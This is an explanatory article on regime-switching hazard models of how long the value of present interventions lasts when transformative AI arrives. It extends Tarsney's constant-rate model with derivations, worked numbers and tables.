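# Regime-switching hazard models of how long the effects of present interventions last when transformative AI arrives

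## Nullifying events and the model with a constant rate

A regime-switching hazard model estimates how long the effects of a present action will last, assuming that later events may cancel them and that the rate of such events changes at some point. Here the rate changes when transformative AI arrives, which is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The model is used to ask how much a lasting improvement is worth if something may later undo it or bring it about anyway.

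The question matters most to longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future mainly determine what people ought to do now. Someone who spends money on preventing human extinction, or on writing a new right into a constitution, may hope for benefits over thousands or millions of years. The value of the spending then depends on how long the benefit lasts. Transformative AI complicates the estimate because its arrival could undo most of what earlier reformers had achieved, but it could also bring about a lock-in, a moment after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Whatever had survived until then might last for a very long time.

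No paper appears to set out a model with both effects. The published literature does include a model with a constant rate of cancelling events, several models in which extinction risk falls after a dangerous period, and work on how AI could make institutions permanent. The switching model combines these. It is built from the constant-rate model, because its rate stays constant for a while and then switches to a different constant.

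### Hazard rates and the survival curve

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries estimate hazard rates for deaths, engineers for the failure of machine parts. Suppose the rate is the same in every year, and call it r. Over a very short time dt the chance of no event is 1 − r·dt. The chance of no event over t years is the product of t/dt such factors, and as the steps shrink the product approaches

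e^(−rt)

The survival curve gives the probability that an effect has not yet been nullified. At a constant rate of r = 0.01 a year, this probability is 90% after ten years, 37% after a century and about 0.005% after a thousand years. The average wait for a nullifying event is 1/r, or a hundred years here. Because the rate is constant, an effect that has already lasted ten thousand years is as likely to be nullified in the next year as one that began yesterday.

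The expected value of a benefit that may disappear is the benefit in each future year multiplied by the survival curve, summed over all years. Economists use the same arithmetic when they discount at the rate r, but here a benefit in the year 5000 counts for less only because it may no longer exist by then.

### Persistent differences and attractors

Tarsney built the constant-rate model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) to test the objection that, even if the far future is enormous, people's ability to predictably influence it may fade so fast that near-term effects should still decide what they do. The paper applies the model to one kind of long-term project, the attempt to make a persistent difference. Someone making such an attempt acts so that the world is in a state S when it would otherwise have been in the opposite state, not-S. They hope that the world will then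 stay in S, and that without the action it would have stayed in not-S.

The expected value of such a project depends on four factors. Importance is how much better S is than not-S at a given time. Tractability is how much the action can raise the probability of S. Persistence is how unlikely the world is to leave S in any one year. Complement persistence is the same measure for not-S.

People tend to forget complement persistence, the condition that the world would have stayed in the alternative state without the intervention. If a campaign wins a legal right ten years before it would have come anyway, the campaign makes a difference for only ten years, even though the right may stand for a thousand. An effect can also easily persist without being important. Tarsney's example is a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground, which will very probably still be there in a million years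 and would not have been there otherwise, but benefits nobody.

Some long-term projects fall outside this scheme. Trying to speed up economic growth, for instance, may leave people a little better off at every later date without putting the world into a state it would not otherwise have reached. Tarsney sets such projects aside because he thinks persistent differences cover most of the plausible strategies.

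Whether any important difference can persist is an empirical question. In their 2019 working paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill describe the structure we would have to find for one to persist. They treat history as a path through the set of all states the world could be in at a single moment. An attractor state is a subset of these states that the world, once inside, tends to stay in for an extremely long time. Suppose there are two or more attractors of very different value, and the world is in none of them yet but is fairly likely to settle into one before long. An action that shifts the odds between them would then have effects that do not fade.

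Human extinction is their clearest case, since the chance that humans would evolve again is tiny. Human survival is also an attractor, though a weaker one. They also suggest a world government, which would have no rival states to overthrow it and might use surveillance and AI-controlled police to prevent revolt.

The revised paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), renames attractor states "persistent states" and changes the test slightly, requiring that the expected time the world spends in the state be extremely long. A state that would probably end soon can still pass this test if it has a small chance of lasting an enormously long time. The paper's main examples now include futures controlled by artificial superintelligence. A ruling AI could copy itself, watch the whole of society and never age, so it might govern according to its goals for as long as civilisation lasts. An attractor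 is a state that the world tends to enter and is then very unlikely to leave. Extinction and a permanent AI government both fit this description, and the chance of leaving either one can be modelled as a hazard rate.

### Why the rates of good and bad events add

Tarsney represents failures of persistence as exogenous nullifying events, after which it no longer matters, in expectation, whether anyone made the intervention. Let S be the existence of an intelligent civilisation within reach of Earth. A negative nullifying event, such as a self-destructive war or a lethal pathogen, puts the world into not-S. A positive nullifying event puts the world into S. For example, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans had died out, or settlers might arrive from a distant part of the universe.

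A positive event is good news for the world, and it still ends the value of the intervention. The way to see this is to run two worlds side by side, one that starts in S because the intervention succeeded and one that starts in not-S, with the same events striking both. A negative event leaves both worlds in not-S. A positive event leaves both in S. So the worlds differ only until the first event of either kind. If negative events come at the yearly rate a and positive events at the rate b, the chance that neither has come by time t is

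e^(−at) × e^(−bt) = e^(−(a+b)t)

The two rates add, and r in the survival curve is their sum.

The textbook solution for a two-state process gives the same result. A world that starts in S is in S at time t with probability b/(a+b) + [a/(a+b)]·e^(−(a+b)t). A world that starts in not-S is in S at time t with probability b/(a+b) − [b/(a+b)]·e^(−(a+b)t). The difference is e^(−(a+b)t). Both probabilities converge to b/(a+b), the long-run probability of S, which the intervention does not affect.

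Since the rates add, a low one cannot make up for a high one. If nobody would ever repeal a reform, so that a is zero, but it would have come anyway at a rate of 2% a year, the difference it makes lasts fifty years on average. Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for the prevention of extinction, because people can reverse a reform, or achieve it later if it fails now.

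Tarsney uses "exogenous" to mean that the events are statistically independent of the choice whether to intervene, so events that arise within civilisation, such as wars, also count. The assumption of independence is harmless for asteroids but doubtful when the nullifying event is the arrival of AI and the intervention is a grant for AI safety research, because the grant may change how the arrival goes.

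### A million dollars for health or for survival

To put numbers on the model, Tarsney compares two grants of $1 million. One goes to public health in poor countries. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, put the cost of saving a life through vitamin A supplements at about $3,000, so the grant saves about 333 lives. If each life saved adds 30 quality-adjusted life years (each equal to a year in full health), the total is 10,000. Tarsney uses this total as the unit of value, so the health grant is worth 1.

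The other grant pays for work on extinction risks, for example research on pandemics from new pathogens. Its value depends first of all on p, the amount by which it raises the probability that civilisation still exists in a thousand years. Tarsney supposes that if humanity devoted all its labour to this goal for those thousand years, it could raise that probability by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year supply 10¹⁶ hours over the period. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or 2×10⁻¹² of the total, and multiplying that share by the gain of 0.01 gives p = 2×10⁻¹⁴.

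Tarsney considers this figure almost certainly far too low and uses it deliberately to make the case for longtermism harder. The first resources spent on a problem usually achieve more than the average, and early spending can prevent disasters that later spending cannot. Other estimates that Tarsney mentions imply values of p between about 6×10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁷, a range wide enough to affect how the results should be read.

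### The result if civilisation stays on Earth

Suppose first that humanity never settles other stars and that the value of civilisation stays at the same level as long as it exists. Tarsney calls this the steady-state model. Let vₑ be the value that a year of civilisation on Earth adds, and let T be the date at which the story ends in any case. The value of the long-term grant L is then

EV(L) = p · vₑ · ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = p · vₑ · (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

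Tarsney sets vₑ at about six billion quality-adjusted life years per year, roughly what people on Earth enjoy today, or 6×10⁵ in units of the health grant. T is 500 million years, near the earliest date the brightening Sun might make the planet uninhabitable.

The product p·vₑ is 1.2×10⁻⁸ a year. Unless r is extremely small, the term e^(−rT) is close to zero and the value of the grant is about 1.2×10⁻⁸ divided by r, which is the expected benefit per year times the average number of years it lasts. The grant is worth more than the health grant when r is below about 1.2×10⁻⁸ a year, or one nullifying event every 83 million years.

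Tarsney considers this threshold very demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed it. Even with no nullifying events, the grant would be worth only 6.

The threshold is demanding largely because p is low, however. In this model the threshold is proportional to both p and vₑ. Tarsney shows that p = 10⁻¹⁰, together with a future civilisation a hundred times as valuable as today's, raises it to 0.006 a year. The most optimistic published p, 10⁻⁷, would raise it to 0.06 a year without any growth in value. Tarsney is fairly confident that the true rate for extinction is below 0.01. With p at 10⁻⁷, the survival grant therefore does better than the health grant across the whole plausible range of rates, and persistence hardly affects the comparison. Persistence still affects comparisons between long-term projects, which differ mainly in how long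 their effects last.

### The result if civilisation settles the stars

In Tarsney's other model, the cubic-growth model, civilisation spreads from Earth in all directions at a constant average speed u. The region that it fills is a sphere. The sphere's radius grows in proportion to time, so its volume, and with it the number of stars inside, grows with the cube of time. If n(x) is the number of stars within distance x of Earth and vₛ is the value that each settled star adds per year, the equation becomes

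EV(L) = p · ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ · n(ut)] · e^(−rt) dt

The bracketed term is the value to be gained from being in S at time t, on Earth and elsewhere. The survival curve after it is the probability that the grant still makes a difference at that time. Growth raises the value of later years, while nullifying events lower it. Exponential decay eventually outweighs growth as a power of t, so the total is finite for any r above zero.

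Tarsney again chooses cautious inputs. Settlement begins a thousand years from now and proceeds at a tenth of the speed of light. The average star supports 300 million people with lives about as good as happy lives today, which makes vₛ equal to 3×10⁴. The Milky Way has about 200 billion stars, all within some 130,000 light years, and space beyond it is far emptier. The end date T moves to 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out, but T has almost no effect on whether the survival grant beats the health grant.

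One can find the break-even rate by hand. While settlement remains inside the Milky Way, the number of stars reached after t years is about 9.2×10⁻⁸ × t³. Multiplied by vₛ and p, this gives an expected benefit of about 5.5×10⁻¹⁷ × t³ a year. What remains is the integral of t³ against the survival curve. The substitution x = rt turns it into

∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = (1/r⁴) ∫ x³ e^(−x) dx = 6/r⁴

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The value of the grant is therefore about 3.3×10⁻¹⁶ divided by r⁴, and it equals 1 when r is about 1.35×10⁻⁴ a year, one event in roughly 7,400 years. That is Tarsney's headline result. Tarsney places this rate towards the high end of what is plausible for the long run, though within reasonable speculation, so the survival grant probably wins but need not.

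The fourth power explains why r matters so much. Halving the rate makes the difference last twice as long on average, and in twice the time the sphere of settlement doubles in each of its three dimensions. Together these multiply the value by 2⁴, or 16. A rate ten times lower multiplies it by 10,000.

The values that Tarsney reports for a range of rates, in units of the health grant, show the pattern and where it breaks:

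| Nullifying events per year (r) | Average wait for the first event | Value with space settlement | Value on Earth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 years | 1.23×10⁻⁶ | 1.2×10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 3.44×10⁻⁴ | 1.2×10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 3.32 | 1.2×10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 3.32×10⁴ | 1.2×10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 4.74×10⁷ | 1.2×10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million years | 4.49×10¹¹ | 1.19 |
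| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion years | 4.37×10¹⁹ | 5.85 |

The two models agree at the top of the table, because a nullifying event usually comes before settlement has spread far and nearly all the value lies on Earth. With Tarsney's inputs, the settled stars contribute more value than Earth once r falls to about 3×10⁻³. The inverse-quartic rule holds almost exactly between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. It fails around 10⁻⁶, because settlement reaches the edge of the Milky Way after 1.3 million years and there are then few new stars to settle. The rule holds again at about 10⁻⁸, where r is low enough for the wider supercluster of galaxies to matter.

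Lowering r from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ raises the value of the same grant by more than 17 orders of magnitude. (For r = 10⁻⁸, a later passage of Tarsney's paper gives 4.39×10¹², about ten times the figure in the table; the stated inputs yield the table's figure.) By comparison, replacing the 300 million people around each star with as many simulated minds as the star's entire energy output could run would add a little over 15 orders of magnitude, and raising p from 2×10⁻¹⁴ to 1 would add nearly 14.

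The least well-known input is r. In the extinction example, it is the combined rate of later extinction events, the rise of a new intelligent species on Earth, and the arrival of a civilisation from elsewhere. Tarsney assumes that replacement by a new species or another civilisation happens at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁶ a year, so a higher r would have to come from extinction events. Tarsney sees no clear reason to exclude rates as low as 10⁻²⁰, and so reports results for many fixed values of r before considering the effect of uncertainty about which value is right.

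In this model, the expected benefit per year is proportional to t³ times the survival curve, and it peaks at t = 3/r. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the peak comes after about 300,000 years, and 99% of the expected value arrives within about a million years. Tarsney concludes that if rates of that order are typical, people who care about the long term should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

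### Tarsney's reasons for a constant rate

As Tarsney says, a constant r keeps the mathematics simple. It can also be defended as erring on the side of the sceptic. Many longtermists believe in a "time of perils", in which extinction risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. If they are right, the true r declines, so differences last longer and the survival grant is worth more than the constant-rate model implies.

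Tarsney finds the hypothesis plausible but speculative, and cites a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad that argues against it. The usual argument for a decline is that a civilisation spread over many planets could not lose everything in one disaster. But settling other planets protects best against asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change, which are arguably minor risks, and offers little protection against hostile superintelligence or engineered pathogens. Most of the risks that worry people today came from new technology and were unimaginable a century ago. Even if all of them subside, further inventions may bring others. If anything, the last hundred years suggest that the rate is rising.

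In the worked example, the model starts a thousand years from now. Tarsney argues that any time of perils should be largely over by then. The rate may well be roughly constant from that point on.

These are decent reasons for Tarsney's purpose, which was to test whether the case for longtermism survives unfriendly assumptions. They are less useful for estimating what a particular intervention is worth when transformative AI may arrive soon. A constant rate is the cautious choice only if the likely alternative is a falling rate. If the arrival of transformative AI would cancel most existing differences at once, a model with a low constant r overstates the value of nearly everything people do now. Tarsney lists "plausible forms of time-dependence" in the rate among the improvements still to be made.

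### The thousand years before the clock starts

Tarsney's example sets time zero at the year 3022 and allows no nullifying events before then. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry objected to this in a 2022 critique written for a red-team exercise, an organised search for faults in influential work. They imagined a sceptic who doubts that anyone can foresee the important effects of an action even ten years ahead. The example would not convince this sceptic, they argued, because Tarsney assumes that the intervention persists for the first thousand years. They asked for a version without the wait, in which r would capture all of the sceptic's doubt.

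Tarsney's formal answer is that p is the change in the probability that the world is in S in the year 3022, so anything that would cancel the effect before then should already have lowered p. But the estimate of p is a ratio of working hours multiplied by one per cent, and it includes no term for such events. Friedman and colleagues add that adjusting p to meet the objection would introduce complications that are hard to justify.

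The size of the omission depends on the rate of nullifying events. If an action raises the probability of S today and the rate is a constant 10⁻³ a year, 37% of the original difference remains after a thousand years. At 10⁻² a year, about one part in 22,000 remains. For preventing extinction, the lower rate may be more accurate, in which case the correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. For changing laws or public values, 1% a year is not an extreme guess, and the result would then depend entirely on the years the model skips.

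The critics also distinguish nullifying events from fade-out. For example, a campaigner might teach a generation of political leaders how to defuse nuclear crises. The leaders retire, their successors never had the lessons, and after some decades the effect is gone without any particular event having ended it. If the effect shrinks at a constant rate f per year, the benefit at time t carries a factor e^(−ft) as well as e^(−rt), so f adds to r. Someone who estimates r by counting wars, plagues and replacement civilisations will have left f out.

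Starting the model today answers the main objection but removes one of Tarsney's arguments for a constant rate, which relied on the dangerous period being over when the model begins. A single r would have to describe both the politics of the coming decades and whatever kind of society exists a million years after superintelligence, and there is little reason to expect the same rate for both.

Switching rates when AI arrives deals with this by dividing time at a more natural point than the year 3022. From the day of the intervention until transformative AI arrives, nullifying events occur at one rate. The transition then leaves some expected share of the difference in place, from none to all of it, so the model also counts partial losses. Afterwards events occur at a second, possibly far lower, rate. If arrival is a few decades away, most of the difference made by even a fragile reform survives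 until then. At 1% a year, 74% of the difference remains after thirty years, compared with 0.005% after a thousand. The sceptic's doubts remain, but they now concern the transition and the rate that follows it.

Friedman and colleagues share the optimists' view of that later rate. They expect that a civilisation with superintelligent, aligned AI (AI that pursues the goals people intend) would suffer fewer extinction events, which would lower r and raise the value of work towards such a future. They claim this without quantifying it. Where Tarsney's inverse-quartic rule holds, a tenfold error in the later rate changes the value of whatever survives the transition by a factor of 10,000.

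## Adding a change of rate when transformative AI arrives

Suppose a campaign wins a constitutional right this year. Until transformative AI arrives, politicians may repeal the right, or they may reach the point where they would have granted it anyway. The arrival may then sweep away the constitution along with most other institutions. If the right outlasts that, and still would not exist without the campaign, it faces whatever risks the new society holds. The switching model gives each stage its own inputs:

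| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| r₀ | Nullifying events per year before arrival, not counting the arrival itself | 0.02 |
| λ | Chance per year that transformative AI arrives, given that it has not yet done so | 0.1 |
| σ | Expected share of the difference that remains just after the transition | 0.01 |
| r₁ | Nullifying events per year once the transition is over | varies |
| v₀ | Value per year of the whole difference before arrival | 1 |
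| v₁ | Value per year of the whole difference after arrival | 1 |

The baseline values illustrate how the model behaves and do not describe any particular reform. At a rate of 0.02, the campaign's effect would last fifty years on average if transformative AI never arrived. At an arrival rate of 0.1, transformative AI arrives after ten years on average. With σ at 0.01, the transition on average destroys 99% of the difference. Since both annual values are 1, a total of 8 is worth eight years of the full benefit.

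The equation follows from these inputs by standard steps. After transformative AI arrives, the model is Tarsney's constant-rate model with a later starting date.

### Deriving the equation

Before arrival, the campaign still produces its benefit in year t if no nullifying event has come and AI has not arrived. The probabilities are e^(−r₀t) and e^(−λt). If the two kinds of event are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the expected benefit up to arrival is

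∫₀^∞ v₀ · e^(−r₀t) · e^(−λt) dt = v₀ / (r₀ + λ)

For this part of the total, the arrival of transformative AI acts like one more nullifying event, so its rate is added to the others. The baseline gives 1/0.12, or 8.33.

The benefit after arrival depends on whether the difference lasts until then. AI arrives in a short interval dt around year t with probability λ·e^(−λt)·dt. The chance that no nullifying event has come by that year is e^(−r₀t). Adding up the products over all years gives

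∫₀^∞ λ · e^(−λt) · e^(−r₀t) dt = λ / (r₀ + λ)

In general, when two random events have constant rates, the probability that one happens first is its share of the combined rate. In the baseline, the probability that AI arrives while the difference is still intact is 0.1/0.12, or 83%. In the other 17% of cases, something ends the difference before AI can affect it.

The transition leaves an expected share σ. From then on the remainder faces a constant rate r₁, so it lasts 1/r₁ years on average and is worth v₁/r₁ for each unit that survived. Multiplying these factors and adding the benefit before arrival gives the switching equation:

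EV = v₀/(r₀ + λ) + [λ/(r₀ + λ)] · σ · v₁/r₁

The same total also follows from a single integral. Let W = σ·v₁/r₁ be the value of what remains when AI arrives. In each year that the difference is still intact and AI has not arrived, the campaign yields v₀, and there is a chance λ that AI arrives and leaves W. The total is then the integral of (v₀ + λW)·e^(−(r₀+λ)t), which is (v₀ + λW)/(r₀ + λ). *A random observation-based management model of population dynamics and its ecological application* (2020) uses the same identity for a manager who can observe a population and act on it only at random times. The value up to the next observation plus the value from then on, averaged over the random wait, equals one integral discounted at the sum of the discount rate and the observation rate.

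If σ is zero, only v₀/(r₀ + λ) remains, and the chance of AI arriving acts exactly like a discount rate. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) values scientific research this way. It assumes that past trends are a guide to a policy's effects only while the world stays in its current "epistemic regime", and puts the chance of leaving that regime at 2% a year. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of this, another kind of major economic break for 0.3, and extinction from causes other than AI for 0.08. After the exit, expected welfare no longer depends on the policy, so the policy's effects count only until then, which is fifty years on average.

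Clancy based the AI rate on a panel at the funder Open Philanthropy, whose members put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Many forecasters now expect it sooner. Setting λ to 0.1 and keeping Clancy's other risks unchanged shortens the fifty years to just under ten.

Clancy excludes the later effects mainly because, although the policy may matter for centuries, nobody can tell now whether those effects will be good or bad. The switching model can represent both this uncertainty and outright destruction, because σ is an expectation in which good and bad later effects offset each other. Setting σ to exactly zero is a strong assumption, though, because it makes r₁ irrelevant. If σ were one in a million and r₁ were 10⁻⁹, the benefit after arrival would be worth 833, a hundred times the benefit before it.

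The equation keeps Tarsney's assumption of independence, so it does not cover a campaign to delay AI, which works by changing λ.

The model also assumes that σ and r₁ are independent. Suppose that in half of all futures society stays open after the transition, 2% of the difference survives, and what survives lasts a century on average. In the other half an AI seizes power, nothing survives, and the new order lasts a million years. The average share is 0.01 and the average duration is about 500,000 years, so multiplying the averages gives 5,000 years. The correct figure is 1 year, because differences survive only in the futures where they last a century. Someone who expects σ and r₁ to vary together should calculate the value separately for each kind of future and then take the average.

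### Fixed and uncertain arrival dates

Some people would rather assume a date than a rate. If transformative AI arrives exactly T years from now, the equation becomes

EV = v₀ · (1 − e^(−r₀T))/r₀ + e^(−r₀T) · σ · v₁/r₁

With T fixed at ten years and the other baseline values unchanged, the benefit before arrival is 9.06, and the difference has an 82% chance of being intact when AI arrives. For a random arrival date with the same average, the figures were 8.33 and 83%, so the choice between a fixed and a random date makes little difference here.

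Most real forecasts are neither a single date nor a constant rate. A forecaster might think that AI will come either in two years or in fifty, with equal probability. All that the model needs from such a forecast is M, the chance that the difference is still intact when AI arrives, which is the average of e^(−r₀T) over the possible dates. In this example it is the average of 0.96 and 0.37, or 0.66. A future in which AI never arrives contributes zero to the average. Whatever the shape of the forecast,

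EV = (1 − M) · v₀/r₀ + M · σ · v₁/r₁

The intervention would be worth v₀/r₀ if AI never came and σ·v₁/r₁ if AI came today. Its expected value is a weighted average of the two, and the forecast affects only the weights. In the baseline, the value without AI is 50 and its weight is one sixth, which gives 8.33, as before.

### How a transition can cancel an effect and also preserve it

The baseline totals depend heavily on the rate after arrival:

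| Rate after arrival (r₁) | Average duration after arrival | Value after arrival | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 0.083 | 8.4 |
| 10⁻² | 100 years | 0.83 | 9.2 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 8.33 | 16.7 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 83.3 | 92 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 8,333 | 8,340 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion years | 8.33 million | 8.3 million |

The transition is equally destructive in every row. Its low σ makes it a nullifying event, which removes 99% of the effects that reach it. When r₁ is low, the transition is also an attractor, because the world that emerges will probably stay as it is for a very long time, including any effects that survived. Since σ and r₁ are separate inputs, a transition can be both, so people who argue over whether AI will "wipe the slate clean" or "lock things in" may disagree less than they think.

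The survival curve shows both effects. Suppose transformative AI arrives after exactly ten years and r₁ is 10⁻⁶. Just before arrival, the chance that the difference still exists is 82%. Just after, the expected share is 0.82%, and it is almost the same a thousand years later. Without AI, the curve would fall steadily by 2% a year, reaching 0.82% after about 240 years and two parts in a billion after a thousand. The transition therefore makes the difference less likely to exist from arrival until about year 240, and more likely to exist at every later date.

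Sandberg draws such curves for the survival of the human species in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, a constant hazard rate appears as a downward-sloping straight line, and a change in the rate changes the slope. A risky transition appears as a vertical drop, which multiplies the chance of survival by some weight. If the date of the drop is random, the decline is more gradual but eventually just as large. The weight plays the same role as σ, although σ also covers effects that partly survive.

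The large totals come from an unlikely outcome. If the right either survives the transition whole, with probability σ, or disappears, then the chance that the campaign's effect outlives the transition is 0.83 × 0.01, or one in 120. In the other 119 cases, the effect ends at or before the arrival of AI, usually within about a decade. These odds are the same in every row of the table. At r₁ = 10⁻⁶, almost all of the 8,340 comes from the one case in 120 in which the right survives and lasts a million years on average.

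The table assumes no end date, which begins to matter in its bottom rows. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, applying Tarsney's end date of 500 million years for a civilisation on Earth lowers the total from 8.3 million to about 3.3 million. At 10⁻⁶, the end date makes no difference.

### Two thresholds for the rate after arrival

Most of the value comes after arrival if λσv₁/r₁ is greater than v₀. Solving for r₁ gives

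r₁ < λ · σ · v₁/v₀

which is 0.001 in the baseline. At that rate the benefits before and after arrival are each worth 8.33. If r₁ is well above 0.001, an analyst can ignore the far future and simply ask how much good the campaign does before AI comes. Well below it, the benefit before arrival is a rounding error.

A lower rate is necessary if the arrival of AI is to make the intervention more valuable than it would have been without AI. Because the expected value is a weighted average of v₀/r₀ and σ·v₁/r₁, it exceeds v₀/r₀ only if σ·v₁/r₁ does. This requires

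r₁ < σ · r₀ · v₁/v₀

or 0.0002 in the baseline, one nullifying event every 5,000 years. λ has dropped out, since the arrival date affects the weights and has no bearing on which of the two values is larger. The condition has a simple reading: if the transition destroys 99% of the difference, the remaining 1% must last a hundred times as long as the whole would have lasted without AI.

When r₁ is between 0.0002 and 0.001, most of the campaign's value comes after AI arrives, but the arrival reduces the total. At r₁ = 0.0005, for example, the campaign is worth 25, compared with 50 without AI, even though two thirds of the 25 comes after arrival. Most of the value can therefore come after AI arrives without AI having made the campaign more important.

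Both thresholds rise in proportion to v₁. If the population protected by the right is a hundred times larger after the transition, v₁ is 100 and the thresholds become 0.1 and 0.02. The larger stakes then exactly offset the 99% loss, so arrival raises the value of the campaign if the later rate is at all lower than today's. Only the product of σ and v₁ enters the equation, so an analyst can record a given change under either one, but not both.

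If the value of the difference keeps growing after arrival, σ affects the thresholds much less. Under Tarsney's inverse-quartic rule for space settlement, if σ is a hundred times smaller, r₁ needs to be only about 3.2 times lower (the fourth root of 100) to give the same value after arrival, compared with a hundred times lower if annual value is constant.

### When the arrival rate matters

Current forecasts imply values of λ from about 0.02 to 0.9 a year. A probability P that something will happen within t years implies a constant rate of −ln(1 − P)/t. At the high end, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written in November 2026, gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This implies a rate of 0.4 to 0.9. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano,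 who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, which also implies a rate of about 0.4. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion will happen before 2029, a rate of about 0.1, and a median date of 2040 for full automation, a rate of about 0.05. The low end comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI can outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a median year of 2050 if this happens. Together these imply a 40% chance by 2050, or a rate of about 0.02. All of these forecasts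 are about what AI can do, and society may take longer to change, so the rate for transformative AI could be somewhat lower.

Whether this wide range matters depends on r₁. The table gives total values with the other inputs at their baseline:

| Arrival rate (λ) | Average wait | r₁ = 0.1 | r₁ = 10⁻³ | r₁ = 2×10⁻⁴ | r₁ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 years | 25 | 30 | 50 | 5,030 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 14 | 21 | 50 | 7,160 |
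| 0.1 | 10 years | 8.4 | 17 | 50 | 8,340 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | 2.5 | 12 | 50 | 9,530 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 years | 1.2 | 11 | 50 | 9,780 |

At r₁ = 0.1, the longest wait gives a total 21 times as large as the shortest, because nearly all of the benefit comes before AI arrives and a shorter wait leaves less time for it. At r₁ = 10⁻⁶, the same range of forecasts changes the total by less than a factor of two. The value then lies almost entirely after arrival, and λ matters only through the chance that the difference lasts until AI arrives. That chance is already 50% at the slowest arrival rate, so faster arrival can at most double it. For a reform that might last a million years, refining r₁ or σ would therefore improve the estimate more than refining the forecast of arrival, and almost any recent forecast is good enough.

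The table also shows that earlier arrival lowers the value of the campaign in the columns to the left of 2×10⁻⁴ and raises it in the columns to the right. This result concerns the value of only one intervention and is not an argument for hurrying AI. The calculation also holds σ constant, although a hasty transition might be more destructive. For the survival of the species, Sandberg concludes that people should want a risky transition earlier if it lowers the later risk and is no worse for coming early. The equivalent condition for a reform could easily fail. At r₁ = 10⁻⁶, moving from the slowest arrival rate to the fastest nearly doubles the value, but halving σ from 0.01 to 0.005 would cancel the gain.

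### A turbulent phase

So far the transition has been instantaneous. It might instead take years, in which new generations of AI systems and struggles over who controls them upset basic institutions again and again. One can add this phase as a period of D years with its own rate, rₘ. The chance of getting through it without a nullifying event is

e^(−rₘD)

and this factor multiplies σ. At a rate of 0.3 a year for ten years, the factor is e⁻³, or about 0.05.

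The rate could plausibly rise from today's 0.02 to 0.3 during the transition. This would happen if AI compressed fifteen years' worth of ordinary political change into each calendar year and nullifying events became proportionally more frequent. The rate per calendar year would then be 15 × 0.02, or 0.3, and the reform would be as likely to be nullified in ten such years as in 150 ordinary ones.

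The phase lowers the expected share that remains at its end from 0.01 to about 0.0005. The benefit during the phase itself adds only 0.03 to the total and can be left out. The effect on the baseline totals is as follows:

| Rate after arrival (r₁) | Total without a turbulent phase | Total with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 10⁻³ | 16.7 | 8.8 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 92 | 12.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8,340 | 423 |
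| 10⁻⁹ | 8.3 million | 415,000 |

Both thresholds for r₁ also fall by a factor of twenty. The value after arrival now exceeds the value before it only if r₁ is below about 5×10⁻⁵, and arrival raises the campaign's value only if r₁ is below about 10⁻⁵.

A difference is more likely to survive a phase of uncertain length than one of fixed length with the same average. Suppose the phase has a constant chance of 0.1 a year of ending, so it still lasts ten years on average. The probability that it ends before the difference is lost is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, which is five times the figure for a phase of exactly ten years. The improvement comes from the cases in which the phase ends after a year or two, because most differences survive those. At r₁ = 10⁻⁶, the total is then about 2,090 instead of 423.

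The main danger in adding a turbulent phase is double counting. If σ was estimated by asking how much of the present legal order will remain once things have settled down, it already includes the effect of the turbulent years, and multiplying it by e⁻³ would count that effect twice. The separate phase is useful when σ covers only the immediate shock of arrival, or when the analyst wants to see how much the result depends on the length of the upheaval.

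### When a sudden switch can stand in for a gradual change

AI could also change society without any clear break. In the debate that Patel hosted, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected progress to speed up, probably by a lot, once AI has fully automated AI research. Erdil saw only a 10–20% chance that the next three years would bring a feedback loop strong enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. A sudden switch in the rate of nullifying events is close to a literal description if Kokotajlo is right, but on Erdil's view the rate might drift for decades.

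A gradual change often gives nearly the same answer as a switch. The probability of surviving any period depends only on the total hazard during it, which is the yearly rate added up over the years. Suppose that after arrival the rate starts at rₐ and falls towards r₁, with the gap between them shrinking by the same percentage every year, and let τ be the time the gap takes to fall to 37% of its starting size. The rate t years after arrival is

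r₁ + (rₐ − r₁) · e^(−t/τ)

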